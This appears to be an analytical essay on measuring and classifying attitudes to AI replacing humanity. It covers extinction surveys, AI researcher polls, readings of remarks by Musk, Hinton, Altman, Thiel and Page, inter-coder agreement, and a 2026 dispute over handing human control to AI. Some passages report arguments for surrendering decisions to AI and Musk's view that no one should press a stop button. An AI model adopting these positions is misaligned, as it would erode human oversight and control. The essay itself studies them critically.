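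The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to read one of five versions. One was the basic version, one was about zebras, and in a third the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The fourth added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed many people but would have no future if everyone died. In the utopian version, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it went extinct. The researchers also gave the basic and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or potential) the most important cause.

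The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
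| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the public and student samples, every difference from the basic version was statistically significant except the one for sterilisation among Americans. The reminder added 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in America. Each person read only one version, so the experiment didn't show anyone changing their mind. But the groups were random, so the reminder probably accounts for the difference. Many people who didn't single out extinction were apparently like the nurse and hadn't thought about the distant future until someone mentioned it. Some may also have guessed which answer the researchers expected, since the reminder had "the long-term consequences" in bold.

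Half of the British participants who read the reminder still thought that the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference, but that does not make them all equivalence theorists. If harm increases in proportion to the number of deaths, killing 80% of people does 0.8*D* of harm, and killing the other 20% as well adds 0.2*D* + *L*. Someone will find extinction uniquely bad only if 0.2*D* + *L* is more than 0.8*D*, so *L* must be more than 0.6*D*. Someone who thinks that losing humanity's future is half as bad as killing everyone alive holds a fairly strong further-loss view, but would still say that the first 80% of deaths make the greater difference.

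The same calculation may explain the results for zebras and sterilisation. If people feel less for dead zebras than for dead humans, or if nobody dies, *D* is smaller and a modest *L* can outweigh it. Schubert and colleagues similarly explain that people pay less attention to immediate harm in these cases.

We can't infer from these experiments that many people are indifferent to extinction, since everyone who compared the gaps had ranked it as the worst outcome. We also can't infer how they would rank replacement by AI. Participants in the utopian version read that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture forever. An AI successor might preserve both, and some people who found extinction uniquely bad might have been less troubled by that outcome.

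### What worries AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, 2026) surveyed people who study and build AI. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 researchers, chosen at random from 165,226 who had posted AI papers on an online repository since 2020. About 7.6% began the questionnaire, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. More than three-quarters of these came from people at universities and research organisations, so the results are less informative about the companies that build the most powerful systems. The team also expects that researchers interested in such questions were more likely to answer them.

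Respondents weighed AI's risks against its benefits, chose from lists of possible effects on people's lives and said whether they agreed with various statements. On balance they were positive, and only 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. They also answered an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), while only 3.4% named existential risk.

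O'Donovan and colleagues see the last figure as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to speculative, long-term dangers. But the figure depends on how the team categorized answers. The team separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), all of which can involve replacement. Together with existential risk, these total 10.4%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category.

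The survey can't separate researchers who don't worry from researchers who don't care. Researchers were asked for only one worry, so someone who named deepfakes might still give up her career to prevent human extinction. Even the 1.4% who said that nothing worried them weren't necessarily indifferent. One wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software," which expresses disbelief that AI could do harm. Another researcher was worried not about a rogue superintelligence but about people deploying much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit. Neither said how they would feel if AI did take humanity's place.

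Their answers to another question give some evidence that disbelief in AGI partly explains their calm. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who considered it inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. But disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because about 95% of those who considered AGI inevitable named something else as their main worry. They may have thought that AGI would be safe or a long way off, or that other harms were more urgent. Some may not have cared, but we would need a different question to identify them.

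O’Donovan and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who did use "indifferent" as a category. They placed 0.2% of the scientists, or about five people, and 3.1% of the public in it. But they grouped people by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. A scientist who saw great risks and great benefits would be among the 40.9% they called ambivalent, even if she had no preference between human and AI successors.

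Experts can also rank a risk higher for concern than for severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, asked them to choose the three domains of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 for concern but twentieth for severity. The comparison isn't exact, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose concerns from the full list. Even so, it is a reason not to treat a list of people's worries as a list of what they think would be worst.

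### A 10% chance of catastrophe

A researcher can leave extinction out of her main worries and still consider it alarmingly likely. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers about this several times. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the organisation's newest results, collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median answer of 10% and an average of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

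Those figures are the latest published in the series, but the answers were already 21 months old when they appeared. Employees of the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, were probably underrepresented. In the earlier 2023 edition, the median was 5%, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the way AI Impacts had framed the question. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities because a single number hides how uncertain a researcher is. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that critics have misunderstood its methods and underestimated how robust they are.

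Even if the figures are good forecasts, they don't measure preference. The question combines extinction with loss of control, and people can answer "10%" whether they endorse, regret or don't mind either outcome. The results also don't contradict the London survey. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of losing humanity's future at 10% and is certain that deepfakes will disrupt next year's election. She may well name deepfakes as her greatest worry because the threat is close and she knows what to do about it.

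The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the 2023 answers contradictory for a related reason. In *AI Impacts Survey*, he wrote that he would feel, and does feel, "extreme" concern about a 10% chance of human extinction. Someone who believes in such a chance but feels little concern may be giving the outcome little weight, which would be real indifference. The newest results seem to include such people, since 51% gave a chance of at least 10% but only 46% expressed substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

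But we can't identify indifferent researchers by subtracting one percentage from the other. The question about concern covered the next thirty years, while the general question about extinction had no deadline, so someone who expects the danger in 2090 could give a high probability and feel little concern for now without contradicting herself. She might also be thinking of a different route to disaster, such as a dictator who uses obedient AI to seize power. And 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, though this isn't conclusive evidence that they care about replacement, because safety research also covers lesser harms and some respondents might receive funding for it.

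Working for an AI company doesn't show that someone is indifferent either. In an interview for the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and many worked on safety, so he may not be typical. He could also be wrong about how much good he does. But given his beliefs, it makes sense for him to stay, even though someone who knew only where he worked might think he didn't care.

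To count the indifferent researchers, a pollster would have to ask which future they prefer instead of how likely each one is. She could tell them to assume that AIs will be able to take humanity's place within twenty years, that nobody will die early as a result, and that a vote will decide whether it happens. She could then ask how they would vote, and ask anyone undecided whether a slight improvement to either future would settle their choice. Finally, she could ask whether they would still vote if it cost them a day's wages, to see how much each preference mattered.

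## How do well-known quotations get misclassified?

Most of what we know about famous people's attitudes to AI replacing humans comes from remarks they made, often in answer to a question about something else. People often quote Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Larry Page to show what the builders and funders of AI really want. To classify a remark, we need the exact words, the date and the question that prompted it. Then we can ask what kind of replacement the speaker meant, whether he thought it was good, whether he thought anyone could change it and what he would give up to change it.

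### Musk: merging dates

On 3 August 2014, Musk compared humanity to the program that starts a computer when he wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added, "Unfortunately, that is increasingly probable." According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*, he was following up his own warning that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Leaf (2017), in *Elon Musk Fears A.I*, quotes 2014 remarks in which Musk called AI perhaps humanity's "biggest existential threat" and compared its developers to a man who summons a demon and is sure he can control it.

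Musk's 2014 post is easy to classify because "hope" and "unfortunately" both express a preference. "Increasingly probable" does not rule out prevention, and the next year Musk helped found OpenAI, then a non-profit, to make AI safer. He was worried about the outcome he forecast and held none of the three stances.

On 2 April 2025, Musk referred back to his earlier remark and wrote that it "increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". This time he expressed no regret. In her essay for Arena, Ginevra Lily Davis concludes that he had given up after a decade of trying to save the human future, although she also detects some awe. She may be right, but the post contains only a forecast. Since it refers back to 2014, Musk may have thought he had already made his feelings clear, so the lack of regret in the post does not show that he no longer felt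 any.

In the autumn of 2026, Musk said that if superintelligence travelled beyond Earth to other stars, it would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Teslo takes this to mean that Musk has come to accept that all humans might disappear if something better replaced them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026) reports that he recast his old warning but still has concerns about safety.

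"Great success" is a value judgement, so Musk went further than he had in 2025. But he may have been describing what would count as success if we are a bootloader, without saying that he would rather we were one. Someone can likewise call getting everyone into the lifeboats a great result for a sinking ship without wanting the ship to sink. Musk also didn't say that humans would die out, and Davis points out that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader.

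Musk's other statements suggest that he expects humans to survive without being in charge. In *Elon Musk's Insane Plan for Surviving AI Takeover*, Shapira describes a 2026 interview in which Musk said that humans would soon have only 1% of all intelligence and couldn't expect to control AI for long. He hoped to build AIs that would support human flourishing. Shapira thinks this plan is dangerously flimsy, but if it worked, people would still be alive. Gizmodo quotes Musk's prediction that an AI with long-term aims will care about "extending humanity to the stars", in which case humans would travel with the superintelligence.

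Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, an undated report in a Turkish business magazine, comes closest to settling the matter. According to the magazine, Musk said that nobody can stop AI any longer, and that if there were a stop button, nobody should press it. The first claim is fatalistic about AI development, while the second shows that he would want development to continue even if it could be stopped. He expected people to lose control within ten years but thought the most likely outcome was extraordinary abundance for everyone. Even so, wanting AI despite an expected loss of control doesn't necessarily mean wanting to lose control.

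Musk has probably changed his mind. Davis recounts that in 2012 Musk told Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if disaster struck Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there. The spread of AI through space was then a flaw in Musk's plan, but by 2026 he saw it as a success. He still worries about AI, however. On 19 October 2026, he warned that extremely persuasive AIs would overwhelm many people, possibly including him, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026).

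Anyone who uses the 2014 post to show that Musk opposes replacement, or the 2026 post to show that he has always wanted it, is treating a statement from one year as his position in every year. Each year needs a separate classification, and we have too little evidence to choose one for 2025.

### Hinton: reading a forecast as a wish

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Days later, at a conference run by *MIT Technology Review*, an interviewer asked him what the worst conceivable outcome was. Hinton answered that it was "quite conceivable" that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He explained that digital intelligence couldn't evolve by itself, so biological intelligence had to create it. He said that it might then keep people around for a while to run the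 power stations, but perhaps not after that.

The interviewer had asked Hinton for the worst case, so we know he thought this outcome was bad. Without the question, he could be mistaken for Richard Sutton welcoming humanity's successors, because "passing phase" is detached language and readers may take his calm about human extinction for acceptance. Scientists often describe terrible things calmly, as an oncologist does when she explains how a tumour spreads. Hinton also said only that the outcome was "conceivable", which is weaker than a forecast.

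He was gloomier about whether anyone could prevent it. At the same event, he said it might be sensible to stop developing AI but naive to think that people would. He had not signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause because, he explained, the Chinese wouldn't stop if Americans did. This is pessimism about what governments and companies will choose to do, and it comes close to fatalism. Yet before the end of the month he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in 2025 he signed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. A person who thinks nothing can help has little reason to keep campaigning, though someone might sign such a call merely to put his opposition on record.

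Hinton's campaigning in 2025 can't prove what he wanted in May 2023, because he could have changed his mind, as Musk apparently did. The interviewer's question is better evidence, since it comes from the same interview as his answer. We can be very confident that he didn't endorse replacement and wasn't indifferent to it, and fairly confident that he wasn't a fatalist.

### Altman: taking a joke literally

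In June 2015, when Sam Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he said at a technology conference hosted by Airbnb that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". He added that there would be great companies in the meantime. People often leave out "sort of" when they repeat this, which makes him sound more certain and less playful. People who quote either version usually omit the question he was answering.

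Critics quote Altman's line as evidence that he would risk the world for profit, which would be close to indifference. But the line is slight evidence that he did care, because the joke is funny only if everyone, including him, knows that the end of the world matters more than any company. The evidence is slight because people also joke about a danger so that they can mention it and carry on as before.

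We can't tell from a joke which parts the speaker means, so we need something serious he said around the same time. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The following month he called on governments to regulate it. So he was serious about the danger. But the greatest threat to humanity may still be unlikely, so his essay doesn't support the words "most likely" in the joke.

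In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which became public through their later lawsuit, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He was nearly a fatalist about whether people would build AI, but he thought it mattered who did. That belief, like the call for regulation, makes sense only if the outcome is still open.

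The joke on its own is unclear. With the blog and the email, we can say with moderate confidence that in 2015 Altman saw human extinction as a terrible risk and the arrival of AI as almost unavoidable. His later views need a separate entry. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that humans could either be a biological bootloader and fade away or work out how to merge with machines, and that merging was probably the best case. This is a preference for transformation, which no one could have inferred from the joke.

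Dismissing Altman's 2015 line because it was a joke would also be a mistake, since it reflected a real fear that he had put in writing four months earlier.

### Thiel: cutting off the answer

In June 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed the investor Peter Thiel for a *New York Times* podcast. According to Complex, Thiel said that AI was better than the alternative, which was "nothing at all". Douthat then brought up enthusiasts who see AI as a route to a "successor species" or a merger of mind and machine, and suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. When Thiel didn't answer at once, Douthat said, "You're hesitating," and then, "This is a long hesitation." He asked again whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said, "Yes."

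Many commentators on the exchange focused on the pause. Torres's *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* has an introduction about tech moguls who "equivocate on whether humanity ought to continue". Its subtitle describes such people, "from Peter Thiel to Elon Musk", as indifferent to humanity, then says that many of them regard its replacement by digital posthumans as progress. These are different stances, since a person who regards that replacement as progress isn't indifferent to it. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* concedes that Thiel said nothing overtly monstrous in the interview, but describes his attitude to the most important questions of human existence as disturbing.

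*Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, in the Christian magazine WORLD, is more sympathetic and attributes Thiel's hesitation to his religious views. Thiel thinks excessive fear of catastrophe could lead people to give up their freedom to a tyrant who promises "peace and safety". On this reading, a question about whether humanity should survive sounds to him like the way such a tyrant would begin to win people over.

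During the pause, Thiel said that the question contained many others, and after "Yes" he added that he would also like people to "radically solve these problems". He described the transhumanist ideal as turning the natural human body into an immortal one, and complained that the changes people make to their bodies today are far too small. He then argued that Christianity demands even more, because it requires the soul to change as well.

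This answer makes his hesitation easier to understand. Douthat had just mentioned successor species and mergers, so "the human race" could have meant people as they are now or whatever they might turn into. Someone who wants immortal bodies for everyone would answer "no" to keeping people as they are and "yes" to their survival. He may also have been worried about how the clip would look or had real doubts, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the length of his pause.

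A reader who stops at Thiel's pause will probably call him indifferent, while one who stops at his "Yes" will think he wants humanity to stay roughly as it is. His full answer supports, with moderate confidence, the classification that he endorses one kind of replacement, transformation, and rejects extinction. His fears of stagnation and tyranny suggest that he wouldn't accept tight controls on technology to prevent the other kinds of replacement.

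### Page: relying on hearsay

Vox states as fact, without giving a source, that in 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" because Page thought people should let digital minds take over. We know of the accusation from people who were there, chiefly Musk, who has repeated the story in interviews, and Max Tegmark, who described the argument in *Life 3.0*. Page seems never to have given his own version in public.

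Tegmark writes that Page and Musk argued late into the night at a party, with Page defending digital life and accusing Musk of treating some forms of life as inferior merely because they were made of silicon. The date is uncertain. Landymore places the argument at Musk's 2015 birthday party, while Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a very similar argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party. The two men may have quarrelled more than once, or someone may have misremembered.

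The wording has also changed in the retelling. Landymore says Page argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and credits this to Tegmark's recollection, via the *Wall Street Journal*. In the book, that phrase is Tegmark's own definition of digital utopianism, the position he says Page defended. A reader who sees it in quotation marks beside Page's name will naturally think Page said "desirable", the word that would make him an endorser. Landymore writes only that Page "may be" a proponent, but few people will remember that qualification after reading a headline about industry figures who hope AI will wipe out humankind.

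In Isaacson's account, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence or even consciousness, which sounds more like indifference. So the witnesses may disagree about the point we want to settle. Isaacson spent two years following Musk around and probably depended on him for much of the story. Musk isn't a neutral witness to what Page believed, because he had lost his friendship with Page over such arguments and went on to compete with Google.

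Calling someone a speciesist rejects one reason for preferring humans, but it doesn't imply wanting humans to lose control. An animal-rights campaigner can say that a cow's pain matters as much as ours without wanting to put cows in charge. Similarly, Page could have thought that a conscious machine would matter as much as a person and still have wanted both to flourish. Only Tegmark's longer account, in which Page says that digital minds should be free, gives us grounds for thinking he favoured a loss of human control.

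Coders can use Tegmark's book instead of the later retellings by Landymore and Vox, but nobody can check the book against the conversation itself. A coder should therefore label the source as "Tegmark's account of Page" and judge separately whether the account is accurate and what stance it describes. If she is 80% sure of each judgement, and the two are independent, she has a 64% chance of being right about both.

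The table gives one possible classification of each remark, using the speaker's other statements from about the same time.

| Remark | Which replacement? | Is it good? | Can anyone change it? | What would he give up? | Stance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014 | Not stated | No | Apparently | Not stated | None of the three; worried | High |
| Musk, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear | – |
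| Musk, 2026 | Loss of control | Apparently, if humans do well | No | Nothing; he wouldn't press a stop button | Conditional endorsement and fatalism | Moderate |
| Hinton, 2023 | Loss of control, then extinction | No | Doubtful | His job at Google, in order to warn people | None of the three; worried | High |
| Altman, 2015 | Extinction | No | Not whether AI comes, but how it turns out | Not stated | None of the three; worried | Moderate |
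| Thiel, 2025 | Transformation | Yes | Not stated | Probably not freedom or growth | Endorsement | Moderate |
| Page, about 2015 | Loss of control | Yes, in Tegmark's account | At least its timing | Not stated | Endorsement | Low |

### Taking an argument apart

Another careful reader might fill in that table differently. Koçak and colleagues have tried to make this kind of reading systematic, although they classify arguments rather than stances. Their method for analysing the Lex Fridman podcast has four steps:

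1. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarise what a guest said about AI's risks and effects. A third, GPT-4.1, compares both summaries with the transcript and writes a final one.
2. Working from that summary, the first two models separately list the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. They label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, and note whether the guest stated it or left it unspoken.
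3. They connect the premises with symbols. A plus sign joins premises that work together, an arrow leads from premises to what they support, and a caret marks a value judgement about whatever comes before it.
4. A program checks that the result is well formed, and GPT-4.1 chooses the better version or combines them.

For example, in part of his case against alarm, Yann LeCun forecasts that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and claims that these assistants will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The models join these premises to two others, that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs and that new AI techniques spread quickly through the industry. An arrow leads from all four to his conclusion that the risks are manageable.

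The models supply unspoken premises on the assumption that speakers intend their arguments to make sense. Roman Yampolskiy said that permanent control of a superintelligence would require complex software with no bugs for a hundred years or more. That requirement makes control impossible only if nobody can write such software, so the models added the premise that nobody ever has. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the study needed at least one such premise.

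This assumption works well for a long argument but is risky for a short post. Musk's 2014 post contains a value judgement and a forecast, while his 2025 post contains only the forecast. A coder looking for an attitude in the 2025 post could read into it either the regret of 2014 or the "success" of 2026. Both readings are plausible, so the coder has to leave the attitude unspecified.

The first step causes more trouble for anyone identifying stances. Koçak and colleagues told the models to leave out Fridman's side of the conversation, and they regard digressions and broken delivery as noise. That is reasonable for finding arguments, but the same procedure would remove the question about the worst case from Hinton's interview and probably the pause from Thiel's. A coder looking for stances should work from the recording or a full transcript and copy out the question before the answer.

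The researchers also label each conclusion as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic about a given topic. These labels don't correspond to stances either. For example, they cite roboticist Sergey Levine's argument that today's systems are too unreliable rather than too capable, which counts as optimistic about existential risk but pessimistic about the reliability of AI. Someone who looked forward to human extinction could be hard to place on this scale, because he would welcome the outcome that most people consider the risk.

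Two doctoral students checked the extraction. They wrote out the arguments in thirty summaries themselves, then judged the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 chains of reasoning and had found arguments that the models missed. After the researchers improved the method, the students had almost no reservations about the chains from the same thirty summaries.

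This is encouraging, but accepting someone else's analysis is easier than producing the same one independently. One student listed inequality as a separate conclusion of Andrew Ng's, while the models treated it as a premise for another conclusion. The student accepted the models' version and remarked that human readers would differ in the same way. The students also checked the chains against summaries, so they could not notice a joke or question that a summary had left out.

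### Measuring agreement

To test whether people can identify stances reliably, we would have two coders label the same statements separately, then compare their answers. Suppose they sort 100 statements into endorsement, fatalism, indifference and disbelief, and choose the same label for 70. They would have matched on some statements even if they had labelled them at random, so 70% agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds.

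If each coder uses the four labels 50, 30, 10 and 10 times, the probability that they match by chance is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.36. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with this chance agreement *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.53

Chance alone would produce 36 matches among the 100 statements. The coders matched on 70, which is 34 more than chance out of a possible 64, so kappa is about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On a widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate", though the boundaries are arbitrary. The estimate is imprecise because there are only 100 statements, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.67.

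Kappa is most useful when one label is rare, as endorsement probably is. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 statements is an endorsement, and each says yes to 10. They would agree on 82 by chance. If they actually agree on 88, kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33. With 12 disagreements, they agree on only four endorsements, despite agreeing on 88% of the statements overall.

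Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. Mistaking conditional endorsement for endorsement counts the same as mistaking it for disbelief. Cohen later devised a weighted version for cases like this, but someone has to choose the weights. Calculating kappa separately for each of the four questions is more informative. If coders agree about whether a speaker thinks replacement is good but not about which kind of replacement the speaker means, they need better definitions of the kinds.

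A high kappa also does not show that the coders are right. Two people who had read only Landymore's headline would probably agree that Page hopes for human extinction. Coders can also agree because they share an opinion of the speaker. Hiding the speakers' names would help, though many coders would still recognise Musk from the word "bootloader".

### Allowing "unclear"

Coders should be able to answer "unclear" for Musk's 2025 post, because if they have to choose a stance, they can only guess. If their guesses differ, their agreement looks worse than it should, and if they guess alike, the study reports a stance that nobody has evidence for.

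Suppose that 18 of the 30 disagreements in the first example concerned remarks of this kind, and that both coders would have labeled them unclear if given the option. They would then agree on 88 statements. If the other labels kept the same proportions, chance agreement would fall to about 0.27 and kappa would rise to about 0.83. Kappa would rise because the coders no longer had to invent answers, not because they read the statements better. Koçak and colleagues took a similar precaution when they compared opposing arguments. In 49 pairs about existential risk, the models classified the conclusions as conflicting but identified no premise on which the arguments diverged, and the researchers allowed that as an answer.

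An "unclear" label is also easy to misuse. Two coders could agree perfectly by applying it to every statement, so a study has to report how often they used it. They shouldn't apply it to a speaker who clearly says he can't decide between a human future and an AI one, because we know what he thinks.

Recording why a remark is unclear helps show what evidence could clarify it. If the question is missing, as it is from most versions of Altman's joke, someone can look for the recording. If we have only a witness's word, as with Page, a second witness or a statement from Page himself might help. Musk's 2025 post is complete but states no preference, so the only way to learn what he wanted that April is to look at what else he said that spring.

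## What did the dispute of November 2026 over handing control to AI show?

In November 2026, people at the leading AI companies argued in public about handover, the voluntary surrender of human control to AI. Some explained their reasons at length, which gives us much more evidence of their beliefs than a joke or a one-line post would. But reporters and executives often used one word for several different beliefs.

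### From a lecture to a headline

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already lectured at Harvard against what he calls the "silent consensus", the belief that humans will lose their leading place in the world. He turned the lecture into an essay, which the blogger Zvi included in his weekly round-up, *AI #195*, on 19 November. On 18 November, at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said on X that people "should not be okay with" a handover.

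None of these critics had named Anthropic, but on 25 November Mills linked their statements to it. She reported in Axios, citing unnamed sources, that executives were pushing back against a common view inside the company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She added that a consensus had developed among "some employees" that people will, "and in many cases should", hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

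Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Axios told Castro it stood by its report. Elon Musk reposted Amodei's statement with the single word "Interesting", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. A coder would have to label that remark unclear.

The headline of Mills's report made a stronger claim than the report itself. In the headline, AI leaders clash over "surrendering human free will". Her first sentence is about "some" decision-making power, and she mentions free will only as something critics fear people would eventually lose. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, then changed "common" to "prevailing" and left out "in many cases".

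Amodei denied both the headline's version and a milder one, that people should turn over governance to AI. But he was speaking for himself, and the spokesperson's reply was about him and Claude. Neither addressed Mills's main claim, which was about what Anthropic's other employees believe.

### Four beliefs about handover

The people in this dispute were discussing at least four beliefs:

- Handover will happen.
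- Handover should happen, because a society run by AI would be at least as good as one run by people.
- Handover is the least bad option left.
- AI should do whole tasks unaided, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

The supporters Mills describes think that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to driving, and say that once statistics show autonomous cars are safer, people should drive much less, if at all.

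The comparison works for driving because nearly everyone agrees on what a good journey is, and we can count the crashes. But much of government is deciding what to aim for. Statistics might show that a lower speed limit would save 500 lives a year, and we would still have to decide how much longer journeys should take to save them.

Whether handover is the least bad option depends on whether people could instead decline to build superintelligence, or build it and stay in charge. The AI company employee whom Teslo quoted thinks it is too late not to build it and sees no way to stay in charge, which leaves handover or death. Zvi also thinks that every scheme for staying in charge is either unstable or worse than handover, but he thinks people can still choose not to build superintelligence, and he prefers that.

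### Amodei's reply and his earlier remarks

Amodei's main argument, in the full post that NDTV Profit reproduced, is about legitimacy. Advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it produces better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He says the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI, so evidence that AI would govern well shouldn't change his mind.

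He describes his view of automating particular tasks as mixed. He thinks it will save many lives, but gives four reasons for caution:

- If AI builds its own successors too autonomously, it may improve faster than people can control or adjust to.
- Automation may destroy jobs so quickly that people need time to adapt.
- Researchers who use AI to study alignment may not be able to trust its work.
- People may prefer to do some things themselves, even if AI would do them better.

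Critics have compared the post with several of Amodei's earlier statements. An AFP report carried by The Straits Times quotes his forecast from late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will give orders to people and to other AIs. Mills's longer quotation begins "the AI systems will be the PIs". A PI, or principal investigator, is the scientist in charge of a research project, and Amodei was describing how the usual arrangement of a professor supervising graduate students might be reversed. Without the mention of PIs, a reader could think he meant leaders of countries. The remark shows only that he expected AI to direct scientific work, including the work of some people. This is compatible with human government, because the head of a laboratory still has to obey the law.

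AFP's other quotation comes from a February 2026 interview with the *New York Times*, in which Amodei said that "we really want" AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The word "want" makes this a preference, not only a forecast. According to Mills, he noted that society would need time to adapt. Mills also reports, though AFP does not, that he expects "many cases" in which people will prefer to keep control even though AI would decide better. Together, the remarks support AI making some decisions in which mistakes kill people, while humans keep others for reasons besides accuracy.

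This fits his November post, but he hasn't said how far "life-critical" extends. Braking for a pedestrian is life-critical, and so is deciding whether to evacuate a city or respond to a missile attack. Handing over all such decisions would give AI a large role in governing.

The Straits Times reports that Amodei didn't address his previous remarks, but his post answers one about weapons. He had told CBS, also in February, that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. In November he called it "fairly absurd" to cite this as a difference from other companies, because Anthropic had refused to let its existing models be used in autonomous weapons, even under threat of legal sanctions. The two positions are consistent, since he could think such weapons are too unreliable now but will be necessary later. Still, he was willing to consider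 letting machines decide whom to kill, which delegates much more to them than letting them drive a car.

A passage in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with human control. It describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement that might derive from human values. People whose income depended on an AI's opinion of them would have lost a lot of control, even if they still held elections. Amodei offered this as one of several possibilities, including a universal basic income, so the passage shows that he was willing to consider such an economy, not that he favoured it.

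Mills also cites an old Anthropic slide that came to light during litigation, which she says described the company's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* gives a fuller version and attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. The fuller version is a question, "What is our vision for a better world" in five, ten or fifteen years, with the phrase about a god in brackets. Kaplan may have meant the phrase as an answer, a joke or a description of what other people expected. Zvi, who dates the slide to 2023, found nothing closer to handover in Amodei's public statements, and points out that the words on the slide weren't Amodei's.

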